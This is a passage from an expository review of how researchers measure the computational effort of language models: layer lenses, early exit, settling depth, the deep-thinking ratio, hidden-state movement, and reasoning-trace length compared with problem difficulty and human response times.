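Csordás and colleagues also found signs that training matters. Small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more of their layers for later operations, while retraining Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problem changed little. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers, trained only to compose permutations, also used extra layers. Transformers can therefore learn to build on earlier layers when training rewards it. Models trained on general text seem to do this much less, and the evidence that they do it more for harder problems comes mainly from one family-relations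 task.

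## The layer at which a prediction settles

Several of the studies of effective depth read predictions from a model's intermediate layers. Researchers also use these predictions to find a token's *settling depth*, the first layer at which the intermediate prediction comes close to the final one. Unlike the number of layers, the settling depth varies from token to token, so it might show where in a text the model needed more computation.

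### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

To score every token in the vocabulary, a transformer normalises the state after its last layer and multiplies it by an output matrix. The scores are called logits. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same steps after an earlier layer:

scores = *W* × Norm(*h*)

where *h* is the state after that layer and *W* is the output matrix. A middle state may contain the answer in a form that this matrix can't read, because the matrix normally receives only final states. The tuned lens, which Belrose and co-authors introduced in 2023, therefore adds a correction for each layer:

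scores = *W* × Norm(*A* × *h* + *b*)

Training adjusts the matrix *A* and the list of numbers *b* so that the reading comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses in a 12-layer model, by how often the top-ranked token was the correct next one:

| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
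| 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

In this model, "Lincoln" was the top prediction after "Abraham" from the first layer on. In a phrase about the speed of light, "second" became the top prediction only after the last layer.

The tuned lens's corrections partly stand in for the later layers. Curth and colleagues therefore used the logit lens for their family stories, because they wanted to know how close a state was to showing the answer directly, not what later layers would compute from it. The choice of lens can greatly change the settling depth. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) reports readings after every fourth layer of OLMo3-7B, which has 32 layers. The logit lens showed the final token from layer 24 on, another method from layer 20, and the paper's own method from layer 16.

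A lens also can't show whether the model uses what the lens finds. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that they may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accordingly describes the logit lens as correlational rather than causal.

### Stopping at an early layer

Early-exit systems use such readings to save computation. They read a prediction after an intermediate layer and, if the top token's probability is above a threshold, output that token and skip the remaining layers. A successful exit is stronger evidence than a lens reading because the model produced the token without those layers.

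*River-LLM* (2026) estimates that a one-billion-parameter Llama model with specially trained exit layers could run up to 3.3 times as fast on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, with a 6% drop in accuracy. The estimate assumes that deciding when to exit takes no time. It also ignores that when a later token goes through layers an earlier token skipped, attention needs the earlier token's states from those layers, which the model never computed.

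Without special training, models can skip far fewer of their layers. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, gave their test system a measure of how similar each layer's prediction was to the final one, which a real system would not have. They then looked for the largest share of layers it could skip while losing no more than about five percentage points of accuracy.

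| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models generally offer less room for early exit, although GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is an exception. The last layers may mostly convert a nearly finished prediction into a form that the output matrix can use, so these low figures don't show that nearly every layer does substantial new work.

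### Common words settle first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four older models that don't write long reasoning traces. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the", compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early common-token predictions. The researchers interpret them as guesses based on word frequencies, made before the network has gathered enough context.

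The logit lens shows the opposite, with mostly rare tokens in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens being inaccurate in those layers. They also tested whether the tuned lens itself favours common tokens by retraining it with a thousandth of the usual weight on "the". That word was still the second most frequent prediction in the early layers.

They then recorded the earliest layer at which the model's eventual choice of token ranked first. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, this was around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. When Pythia correctly recalled a fact of three tokens, such as "New York City", the first token reached the top rank at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. "York" is much easier to predict once "New" is in the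 text.

The result for determiners is weaker evidence about effort than it looks. If the early layers favour "the" almost regardless of the text, they will predict correctly whenever the answer is "the". Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they recorded the last time, rather than the first, that a token reached the top rank. This doesn't fully remove the problem, because a default guess can also stay at the top when no other token replaces it.

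On multiple-choice questions, their lens readings suggested that the first half of the network moves the permitted answers to the top of the ranking and the second half chooses among them. They tested this by taking the state at one layer from a question about sentiment and copying it into the same layer while the model answered a question with options A to D. Pythia still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. For Llama3-8B, the lens did not correctly predict the layer at which this switch happened.

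### The deep-thinking ratio

In February 2026, Chen, Peng and colleagues proposed in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* using settling depth to measure how much effort a model puts into a whole answer. They had noticed that when GPT-OSS-120B answered a science question, words such as "and" and "is" settled in early layers, while tokens after "+" or "=" settled in late layers. Their deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens that settle in late layers.

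To calculate it, they read a probability distribution from every layer with the logit lens and compare it with the final distribution by Jensen–Shannon divergence:

*D* = *H*((*P* + *Q*) / 2) − ½ *H*(*P*) − ½ *H*(*Q*)

Here *P* is the final distribution, *Q* is the one read from the layer, and *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is: *H*(*P*) = −Σ *P*(*v*) log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*v*), summed over all tokens *v*. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. (With natural logarithms, the maximum would be 0.69. One of the thresholds the researchers tried, 0.75, would then count every token as settled at the first layer.)

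A token's settling depth is the first layer at which *D* is at or below a threshold *g*, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.5. A token settles late if its settling depth is at least ρ × *L*, rounded up. Here *L* is the number of layers and ρ, the depth fraction, is 0.85. In the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B, the late layers are therefore 31 to 36.

Suppose a model with 10 layers ends up certain that the next token is "13". The probability of "13" might develop like this:

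| Layer | Probability of "13" | Divergence from the final prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.96 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.93 |
| 5 and 6 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 7 | 10% | 0.76 |
| 8 | 20% | 0.61 |
| 9 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.00 |

The divergence first falls below 0.5 at layer 9, so the settling depth is 9. The late layers start at layer 9 (0.85 × 10 = 8.5, rounded up), so this token counts as late. If 190 of the 1,000 tokens in an answer are late, the answer's deep-thinking ratio is 19%.

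Raising the threshold or the depth fraction can lower the ratio but never increase it. With a threshold of 0.75, the example token would settle at layer 8 and no longer count. With a depth fraction of 0.95, only layer 10 would be late, so the token wouldn't count either. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a lower depth fraction makes more layers late and so lets more tokens count, although they describe it as the stricter choice.

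### How well the ratio predicts correct answers

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at low, medium and high reasoning levels; a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model; and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Each variant answered every question 25 times. The questions came from three competition mathematics sets (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each variant and benchmark, the researchers sorted the answers into five equal bins by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the bins. They did the same for other measures.

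| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty (how far the predictions are from giving every token the same probability) | 0.605 |
| Negative entropy | 0.571 |
| Average log probability of the chosen tokens | 0.527 |
| Negative perplexity | 0.219 |
| Token count | −0.594 |

Accuracy correlated positively with the ratio in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Longer answers were usually less accurate, so the rule of preferring shorter answers also predicts accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.594. In 12 of the 32 combinations, this rule had a higher correlation than the ratio.

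Each correlation is calculated from five averages, so the average correlation overstates how well the ratio predicts whether a single answer is correct. If accuracy in the five bins were 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 64%, and the bins' ratios were evenly spaced, the correlation would be 1, but an answer's ratio would hardly help predict whether it was correct. Five unrelated points would also produce a correlation of 0.687 or more, in either direction, about one time in five, although the consistency across combinations makes pure chance unlikely.

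The result also depends on how one measures the distance between predictions. For GPT-OSS-120B at the medium level, the correlations with Jensen–Shannon divergence were 0.869 on AIME 2025 and 0.895 on HMMT 2025. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related but asymmetric measure, they were −0.698 and 0.409. Chen and colleagues suggest that Kullback–Leibler divergence is unstable when an early layer spreads its probability over many tokens. With the cosine distance between internal states, the correlations were 0.633 and 0.172.

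### Why the ratio isn't a measure of effort

Even a strong correlation with accuracy wouldn't show that the ratio measures effort, because a model can use a lot of computation and still fail, or answer correctly from memory. A more direct test is to change how much the model reasons. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B at three reasoning levels, which differ only in the instructions the model receives. At higher levels, the model wrote more and was more accurate, but its deep-thinking ratio fell.

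The researchers suggest that at higher reasoning levels the model spreads its computation over more tokens, so each token needs less late revision. They conclude that the ratio might not be comparable between models or reasoning levels. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the ratio describes how concentrated late revision is rather than its total amount. In one of their examples, GPT-OSS-120B gave a correct answer in 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0%, and an incorrect answer to the same problem in 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9%. About 700 tokens therefore settled late in the correct answer and about 3,900 in the incorrect one, so measured by total late revision, the model put more than five times as much effort into the incorrect answer.

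The definition also counts a prediction as settled even if it changes in later layers. Chen and colleagues use the smallest divergence up to each layer and call this a strict notion of settling, but it gives the same result as taking the first layer below the threshold. Suppose that layer 3 in the example above had given "13" a probability of 40%, and that this had fallen to zero in layers 4 to 9. The divergence at layer 3 would be 0.40, so the settling depth would be 3, even though the next six layers gave a different prediction. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) avoids this by counting a token as settled at the first layer from which the top prediction matches the final one and no longer changes. By that definition, the token would settle at layer 10.

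The threshold of 0.5 is also lenient. When the final prediction is certain, a layer meets the threshold if it assigns the final token a probability of about 29%, even if it assigns a different token 71%. A threshold of 0.25 would require about 58%, so the final token would have to be the layer's top prediction. When Chen and colleagues tried this stricter threshold with GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA-Diamond, the relationship with accuracy weakened.

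Their own application of the ratio provides further evidence against the effort interpretation. The method, Think@n, generates 48 answers to a question, keeps the half with the highest ratios, and takes a majority vote. It can estimate the ratios from the opening of each answer and stop generating the rejected ones. The researchers tried different opening lengths on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B:

| Tokens used to estimate the ratio | Accuracy of the vote |
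|---|---|
| 50 | 94.7% |
| 100 | 92.0% |
| 500 | 92.7% |
| 1,000 | 92.7% |
| 2,000 | 92.0% |
| The whole answer | 94.0% |

The answers averaged about 6,400 tokens, so 50 tokens are less than 1% of a typical answer. In the published examples, the model spends its first 50 tokens or so setting up the geometry. Late revision in that passage can't measure the effort that went into the solution, yet it selected answers about as well as the ratio of the whole text. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 94.7% and 94.0% is about a fifth of a problem.)

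The opening of a model's reasoning may instead contain a sign of whether the answer will be correct. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested this by predicting correctness from a model's internal states at the first reasoning step. It reports an AUROC of 0.787, 98% of the value for the whole trace. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the first-step AUROC was 0.686.

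An early sign of success would still be useful. On the four benchmarks, Think@n was at least as accurate as a vote over all 48 answers and generated about half as many tokens. However, a vote over a random half of the answers would also have used about half as many tokens, and the main results don't include that comparison. The baseline is also uncertain, since the paper gives the accuracy of the full vote on AIME 2025 as 92.7% in one table and 90.0% in another.

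### Settling depth and effective depth

Studies by Csordás and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues found little sign that models use more of their layers on harder tasks. Wei and colleagues report that early-exit patterns depend mostly on the model and only weakly on the task. Tokens could still differ greatly from one another, because averages over whole answers can hide such differences. For example, late-settling tokens in a 36-layer model might settle at layer 33 on average and all others at layer 15. If the ratio of late-settling tokens then differed by as much as it does between Chen and colleagues' two example answers, the average settling depth would change by less than one layer.

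Effective depth measures which layers contribute new computation, while settling depth measures when an observer can read the next token. In Hu and colleagues' tests of a 64-layer model on GSM8K, the most likely tokens began to match the final ones about 13 layers after the updates had started to reinforce the running state. A token can therefore settle late even if the last layers only strengthen an existing result, in which case late settling wouldn't be a sign of deeper reasoning.

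The prediction of a token can also settle before the network finishes useful computation at that position. The prediction "the" may be certain by layer 5, but layers 6 to 20 can still compute information there that attention passes on to later tokens. Settling depth would miss all of this computation. I think settling depth is informative about when a particular token becomes predictable, but it is a poor substitute for experiments that remove or alter a layer's contribution.

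### Measuring how much the internal state moves

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, May 2026) proposed StALT, a measure that doesn't need a lens. StALT uses how far the state at a given layer moves from one token to the next and how far a token's state moves from one layer to the next. For each token, it averages the movement between tokens over all layers, giving far more weight to the layers that change the state most. It then averages the result over the whole answer.

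The weight of a layer is proportional to *e*<sup>*d*</sup>, where *d* is the distance the layer moves the state. If two layers move the state by 1 and 3, their weights are about 0.12 and 0.88. If the state at those layers moves by 10 and 20 between tokens, the token's score is 0.12 × 10 + 0.88 × 20 = 18.8. In practice, one layer usually gets nearly all the weight. In eight of ten settings, using only the layer with the largest change gave the same AUROC to four decimal places.

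Furuya and Tanimura tested how well StALT separates correct answers from incorrect ones. They cite the deep-thinking ratio but don't compare StALT with it. The table shows the AUROC for their five reasoning models on MATH-500 (competition problems) and on the science and engineering questions in MMLU-Pro. The "shorter answer" columns use only the number of tokens.

| Model | MATH-500, StALT | MATH-500, shorter answer | MMLU-Pro, StALT | MMLU-Pro, shorter answer |
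|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

StALT did best on the Qwen3 models, the family in which the researchers first noticed the pattern. For the other two models, answer length was a better predictor than StALT on all five of their test sets. But StALT measures more than length, because it still separated correct from incorrect answers of similar length in a test with Qwen3-4B on MATH-500.

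The researchers also changed how much reasoning the model had to do. On mathematics problems with integer answers, StALT was lowest for the base version of Qwen3-4B, higher for the version trained to reason with its thinking mode off, and highest with thinking mode on. When they trained the model on solutions to the same problems, StALT fell while accuracy rose slightly, which they interpret as the model relying more on memory.

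A difference in StALT between a base model and a further-trained one might partly reflect larger states. StALT measures absolute distances, but a transformer rescales its state before each layer processes it. If training doubled the size of every state, StALT would rise even though the model computed the same thing. Versions of the measure that used only the direction of the state performed much worse on the reasoning models, so the result depends on the size of the movement.

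Comparing the same trained model with thinking on and off avoids that problem, but the results differed between tasks. On GPQA-Diamond, StALT was highest with thinking off, when Qwen3-4B wrote the shortest answers. Turning thinking on nearly tripled the length and made the model much more accurate, but StALT fell back to the base model's level. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that in longer answers the model spends more tokens recalling knowledge and comparing options, which lowers the average. Chen and colleagues' ratio also fell at higher reasoning levels. Both measures average over tokens, so they can fall even when the model does more computation in total.

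## Length of reasoning and difficulty of the problem

Trace length is a total rather than an average, and it is the count people most often treat as a measure of effort. Reasoning models tend to write more about harder problems. It is less clear how closely length follows the amount of work a problem requires, partly because most benchmarks define a hard problem as one that models get wrong.

### Difficulty estimated from failures

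Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, provide the broadest evidence that length rises with difficulty. They gave 820 newly written problems to 53 test-takers, nearly all of them combinations of a model and a reasoning setting. They then estimated each problem's difficulty from the scores, using a formula from educational testing:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* × (θ − *b*)

In this formula, *p* is the score on a problem, θ is the model's ability, *b* is the problem's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. The full formula also corrects for lenient graders. A problem's difficulty is the ability at which a model is expected to score 50%. The average number of tokens per problem rose roughly exponentially with *b*, and Patel and colleagues report that essentially every model produced more tokens on the harder problems.

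A problem can be difficult in this sense without requiring many steps. In one of the problems, a historian presents a letter dated 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead has a ZIP code, which the United States only introduced in 1963, so the meeting probably never took place. Many models may fail this problem, but solving it requires only one observation and little computation. The token counts also include the input, and some problems come with long documents. The result is good evidence that models write more about problems they tend to fail, but weaker evidence that they write more when a problem requires more steps.

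*Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reports that a model for images and text wrote least on easy items and most on hard ones. But it defines hard items as those that both this model and a comparison model got wrong, so the finding could equally mean that the model writes more when it answers incorrectly.

### Steps in a finite automaton

In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) measured how demanding a task is independently of how well models perform on it. They chose ten tasks that a finite automaton can solve, such as following objects through a series of swaps. Each task has a number of states and a run length, which is the number of transitions the automaton makes to reach the answer. For example, checking whether 00110 contains an even number of ones requires two states, "even" and "odd", and a run length of five.

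The researchers varied run length and the number of states, and estimated the trace length at which each model was most accurate. Across 11 models, this best length had an average correlation of 0.80 with run length, but only 0.23 with the number of states. On average, then, adding swaps to a puzzle about shuffled objects should lengthen the best trace, while adding objects should have little effect on its length. The correlation with run length was at least 0.60 for every model, but the correlation with the number of states varied widely between models, from −0.88 to 0.84, despite its low average.

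For a solver that takes one step at a time, run length is close to the number of sequential steps a problem requires. This is therefore fairly direct evidence that the length of reasoning at which a model does best tracks one kind of demand, though the model may usually write reasoning of a different length.

### The shortest trace that works

In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) compared the usual lengths of models' reasoning with an estimate of the minimum. They asked five models from 2024 to solve mathematics problems under 31 different instructions, such as to use only numbers, ignore grammar or stay under a word limit. For each model and question, they looked for a length in tokens above which answers were correct and below which they were wrong. They call this threshold the question's token complexity. On one competition problem, Claude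 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53 tokens, and all but two of the 31 answers fit it.

On average, the best threshold classified 90% to 97% of a question's answers correctly. These figures overstate how sharp the thresholds are, because the researchers fitted each threshold to the same 31 answers they scored it on. If a model answers a question correctly every time, any low threshold fits perfectly.

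| Model and problem set | Usual length in tokens | Average minimum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 266 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro mathematics | 586 | 121 |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 635 | 172 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GSM8K | 200 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MMLU-Pro mathematics | 324 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MATH-500 | 373 | 105 |

*Usual length is the length when the instruction was to think step by step. The average minimum counts questions the model never solved as zero, which makes it somewhat too low.*

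Both models wrote more on the sets with higher minimums, so average length ranks the sets correctly. But they exceeded the minimum by the largest factor on the easiest set, where they wrote about 11 times as much as needed, which is often called overthinking. Within a problem set, the correlation between a question's actual length and its minimum ranged from about 0 to 0.6, depending on the instruction.

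Token complexity also doesn't measure the problem alone. On the same GSM8K problems, the average minimum was 42.4 tokens for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 17.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Token complexity depends on what a model can do within its forward passes, as do the theoretical minimum lengths for transformers.

### Transformers trained on a search algorithm

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested the link between length and demand with models whose whole training they controlled. The task was to find a path between two cells of a 30 × 30 grid, some of whose cells are walls. They used A*, a standard search algorithm, to produce the training traces. A* repeatedly picks the most promising cell it has found so far, the one with the lowest value of

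*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the distance from the start and *h* estimates the remaining distance by adding up the rows and columns between the cell and the goal. It then adds the neighbouring free cells to its list. The trace has one entry for each cell the algorithm adds or finishes, so its length is proportional to the number of operations.

The researchers trained a transformer with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes generated with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. The model learned to write an A* trace followed by a path, and it found a valid path in 80% of new mazes of this type.

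They then gave it 100 problems with no walls between start and goal. It solved only five, and its traces were often far longer than those of A*. On some of the easiest problems, it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens without producing an answer.

They also tested it on 1,000 mazes of each of five types. Besides Wilson mazes, these were two other loop-free types (Kruskal and depth-first search), cave-like grids that a random walk carves out (Drunkard's Walk), and grids with randomly placed walls, called Searchformer-style. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, report correlations between the length of the model's trace and the length of the A* trace, and add a second model trained on Searchformer-style grids:

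| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wilson | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Wilson | Searchformer-style | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Wilson | All five types | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Searchformer-style | All five types | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The two figures in the first row differ so much that the ordinary correlation alone would be misleading. A few very long traces could explain the gap. If 99 traces in 100 matched A* exactly and the other ran to 32,000 tokens whatever the maze, the rank correlation would be about 0.98, but the ordinary correlation would fall to about 0.3 for A* traces with a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens. On Wilson mazes, the model's trace length still ranked problems by demand almost perfectly.

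Palod and colleagues attribute the pattern to distance from the training data. They argue that the model approximately recalls traces of similar mazes, so trace length appears to track difficulty when the maze is familiar but not when it is unfamiliar. Mazes can be unfamiliar in trace length as well as in type. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on Wilson mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, but only 16.2% of those needing 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

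An important limit of this evidence is that the Wilson-trained model solved none of the Searchformer-style or Drunkard's Walk mazes, so the missing correlation there comes entirely from failed attempts. A trace that never finds a path has no particular reason to be as long as a successful search. The Searchformer-trained model is a better test because it solved between 20% and 62% of each type. Its rank correlation across all five types was 0.51, so its trace length was a mediocre but still somewhat useful guide to demand.

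The number of A* operations is also only one measure of how much work a problem requires. In the researchers' example of an open grid, A* takes 25 operations to find a path of four moves, although someone who saw that there were no walls could work out the path from the coordinates. But the models had learned to imitate A*, so its operation count is a fair standard for their traces.

Another experiment shows that a trace can help even if its length is unrelated to the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the training traces, so that each maze came with its own correct path but a different maze's trace. A model trained on the shuffled traces solved 83.3% of Wilson mazes, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on matching traces and 10.0% for one trained without traces.

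Palod and colleagues extend their warning to large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. This is a considerable extrapolation from a small model trained on only one kind of maze, since large models train on far more varied material. But their explanation is a credible alternative to the usual interpretation of benchmark results. Problems that are hard for models are often also unlike their training data, so longer traces could reflect how unfamiliar a problem is as much as how demanding it is.

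### Why accuracy can rise and then fall with length

A longer trace can include steps that a problem needs, but each step is also a chance to make a mistake. In *When More Is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy first rises with trace length and then falls (an inverted U). The best length increases with the difficulty of the task and decreases with the ability of the model. They attribute these results to the way errors accumulate over the steps.

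A hypothetical model shows why both trends can occur. Suppose a problem takes 24 operations and the solver divides them equally among its written steps. The probability that a step fails is 1% plus 0.1% times the square of the number of operations in it. For a more capable solver, the 0.1% drops to 0.025%.

| Written steps | 24 operations | 24 operations, abler solver | 48 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
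| 2 | 72% | 91% | 17% |
| 4 | 83% | **93%** | 51% |
| 8 | **86%** | 91% | 69% |
| 12 | 84% | 88% | **73%** |
| 24 | 77% | 78% | 71% |

Using too few steps forces the solver to do too much in each, but every extra step adds another fixed 1% risk. The more capable solver does best with fewer steps because it can safely do more in each, while the longer problem needs more steps. If real models behave like this, a shorter trace may mean an easier problem or a better model.

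*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found the same rise and fall for several competition problems from AIME 2024 when R1 answered each one many times. In multiplication, R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and nearly always failed with numbers of more than twelve, however much it wrote.

### Several problems, or several answers to one problem

Length can rise with difficulty and still be a bad sign in a particular answer. Suppose a model answers three problems many times each, and someone sorts the answers to each problem into a shorter and a longer half. (These figures are invented too.)

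| Problem | Average length | Accuracy, shorter half | Accuracy, longer half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 tokens | 98% | 94% |
| Medium | 3,000 tokens | 80% | 66% |
| Hard | 9,000 tokens | 45% | 25% |

In the table, harder problems have longer traces, so average length is a reasonable guide to difficulty. Within each row, however, the longer answers are less accurate. All the answers in a row are to the same problem, so the problem's difficulty can't explain why some are longer. The longer ones may contain detours, repeated checks, or attempts to recover from an early mistake.

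Many studies mix the two comparisons. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what people in a story believe. Errors clustered among the longest responses, most clearly on the most complex benchmark, and the paper attributes this to counterproductive reasoning. But the longest responses may have been to the hardest questions, which the models would have got wrong anyway. The peaks that Lee, Rush and Vafa found have a similar weakness. The researchers mostly turned off random sampling, so a model's long and short answers would usually have been to different instances of a task.

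*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) separated the length of reasoning from the difficulty of the question. In one part of the study, the researchers collected five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared accuracy between the ranks, so every rank covered the same questions. They also varied the amount of reasoning through instructions and token budgets. On tasks they designed to expose weaknesses, accuracy often fell as reasoning got longer. One task says that a person has an apple and an orange and asks how many fruits they have, but adds an irrelevant probability. Claude models became more distracted by such details as they reasoned for longer.

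Comparing ranks doesn't show that the extra tokens caused the errors, because a model may write more after it has gone wrong. Changing the budget gives better evidence of causation. But the tasks were chosen to mislead models, so the results show that longer reasoning can do harm, not that it usually does.

### When models write less as problems grow

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles that they made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which requires moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but their accuracy eventually collapsed. Near that point they began to write less, although they were well below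 their length limits. A short reasoning trace in these tests could therefore come from an easy puzzle or from one the model couldn't solve.

*The Illusion of Thinking* interpreted the collapse as a fundamental limit on reasoning. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, reply that experimental artifacts confound this conclusion, and they describe the problem as an "agentic gap". The models had to write out every move as text, whereas a model with tools could write and run a program. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes over a thousand moves, but a short program can generate them, so how much the puzzle demands of a model depends heavily on the form of the answer.

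Dellibarda Varela and co-authors (2025) repeated two of the puzzles and found support for each side. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When the researchers used only solvable puzzles, models solved much larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight disks, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages.

This dispute is mainly about why the models fail. Even if the critics are right, trace length stopped rising while the number of required moves kept growing. But this decline in trace length doesn't seem to be general. In the GIM results, the hardest problems, which every tested model failed, had the longest traces on average.

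### How training and settings change length

Developers influence the length of a model's reasoning traces through their choice of training examples. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* compares transformers trained on two kinds of trace to find shortest paths in graphs. With the same number of training tokens, models trained on longer traces with backtracking did better on new graphs than models trained on traces of an optimal procedure. Adding arbitrary repetition to the traces didn't help and sometimes worsened performance. Training can therefore favour a method with more steps than the problem requires, if that method is easier to learn.

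Reasoning models usually also go through reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the final answer and training makes successful outputs more likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, it doesn't penalize extra tokens, so the model can keep checking everything twice even if this rarely helps.

The training formula can also make wrong answers longer for reasons unrelated to the problem. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same question. The original version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with a penalty of 1 therefore gets a penalty of 0.001 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.0001 if it has 10,000, so training discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one.

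A length penalty in training favors shorter reasoning. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.02, so a check that takes 2,000 tokens loses 0.04. On an easy problem, where the check raises accuracy from 97% to 98%, it gains only 0.01, so training should remove it. On a hard problem, where it raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, it gains 0.10, so training should keep it. If the developers triple the penalty, the check loses 0.12 and training should remove it from both.

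A moderate penalty on length can thus make length a better guide to difficulty within one model, because it mainly removes the tokens that help least. Wu and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning can bring trace length closer to its best value. But two equally capable models trained with different penalties will produce traces of different lengths for the same problem.

Palod and colleagues suggest that methods for shortening reasoning traces may rest on a flawed premise, because length doesn't reliably indicate effort. But a shorter trace still reduces total computation, whether or not the problem needed the extra tokens.

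Users can also change the length of a reasoning trace through the model's reasoning setting. Patel and colleagues found that going from low to high raised Claude Opus 4.6's ability score by 0.92, enough to lift its expected score on a typical problem from 50% to about 72%. For GPT-5.4 Pro, going from high to extra high added only 0.012, which is within the margin of error. Averaged across models, the gain from low to high was 0.81 on problems about time but 0.33 on geography, where a model is more likely to be missing a fact than a reasoning step. Because the problems were identical at every setting, any difference in trace length between settings comes from the setting, not from how much reasoning the problems required.

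## Reasoning length compared with human response times

Human response times provide an estimate of a problem's difficulty that doesn't depend on any model's training or settings. If the problems that take people longest also produce the longest reasoning traces in models, that agreement between two very different methods is the kind of evidence Campbell and Fiske asked for. Psychologists have used response times to study hidden mental steps since the nineteenth century, and they know that such inferences can easily be wrong.

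### From response times to mental steps

In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders proposed timing a mental step by subtraction. If a person takes 200 milliseconds to respond to a single known signal, and 285 milliseconds when two possible signals call for different responses, subtraction gives 85 milliseconds for telling the signals apart and choosing a response. This assumes that the extra step leaves the others unchanged. If people also prepare differently when they have to choose, the 85 milliseconds include the effect of that difference.

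Saul Sternberg's additive-factors method, from 1969, varies two features of one task instead of comparing two tasks. In his memory experiments, people memorised up to six digits and then judged whether a test digit was among them. Each extra digit in the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time. Blurring the test digit mostly added a fixed amount, however long the list was. Sternberg inferred that people first identify the test digit and then compare it with the list. If blurring had slowed the comparisons themselves, the delay would have grown with the length of the list.

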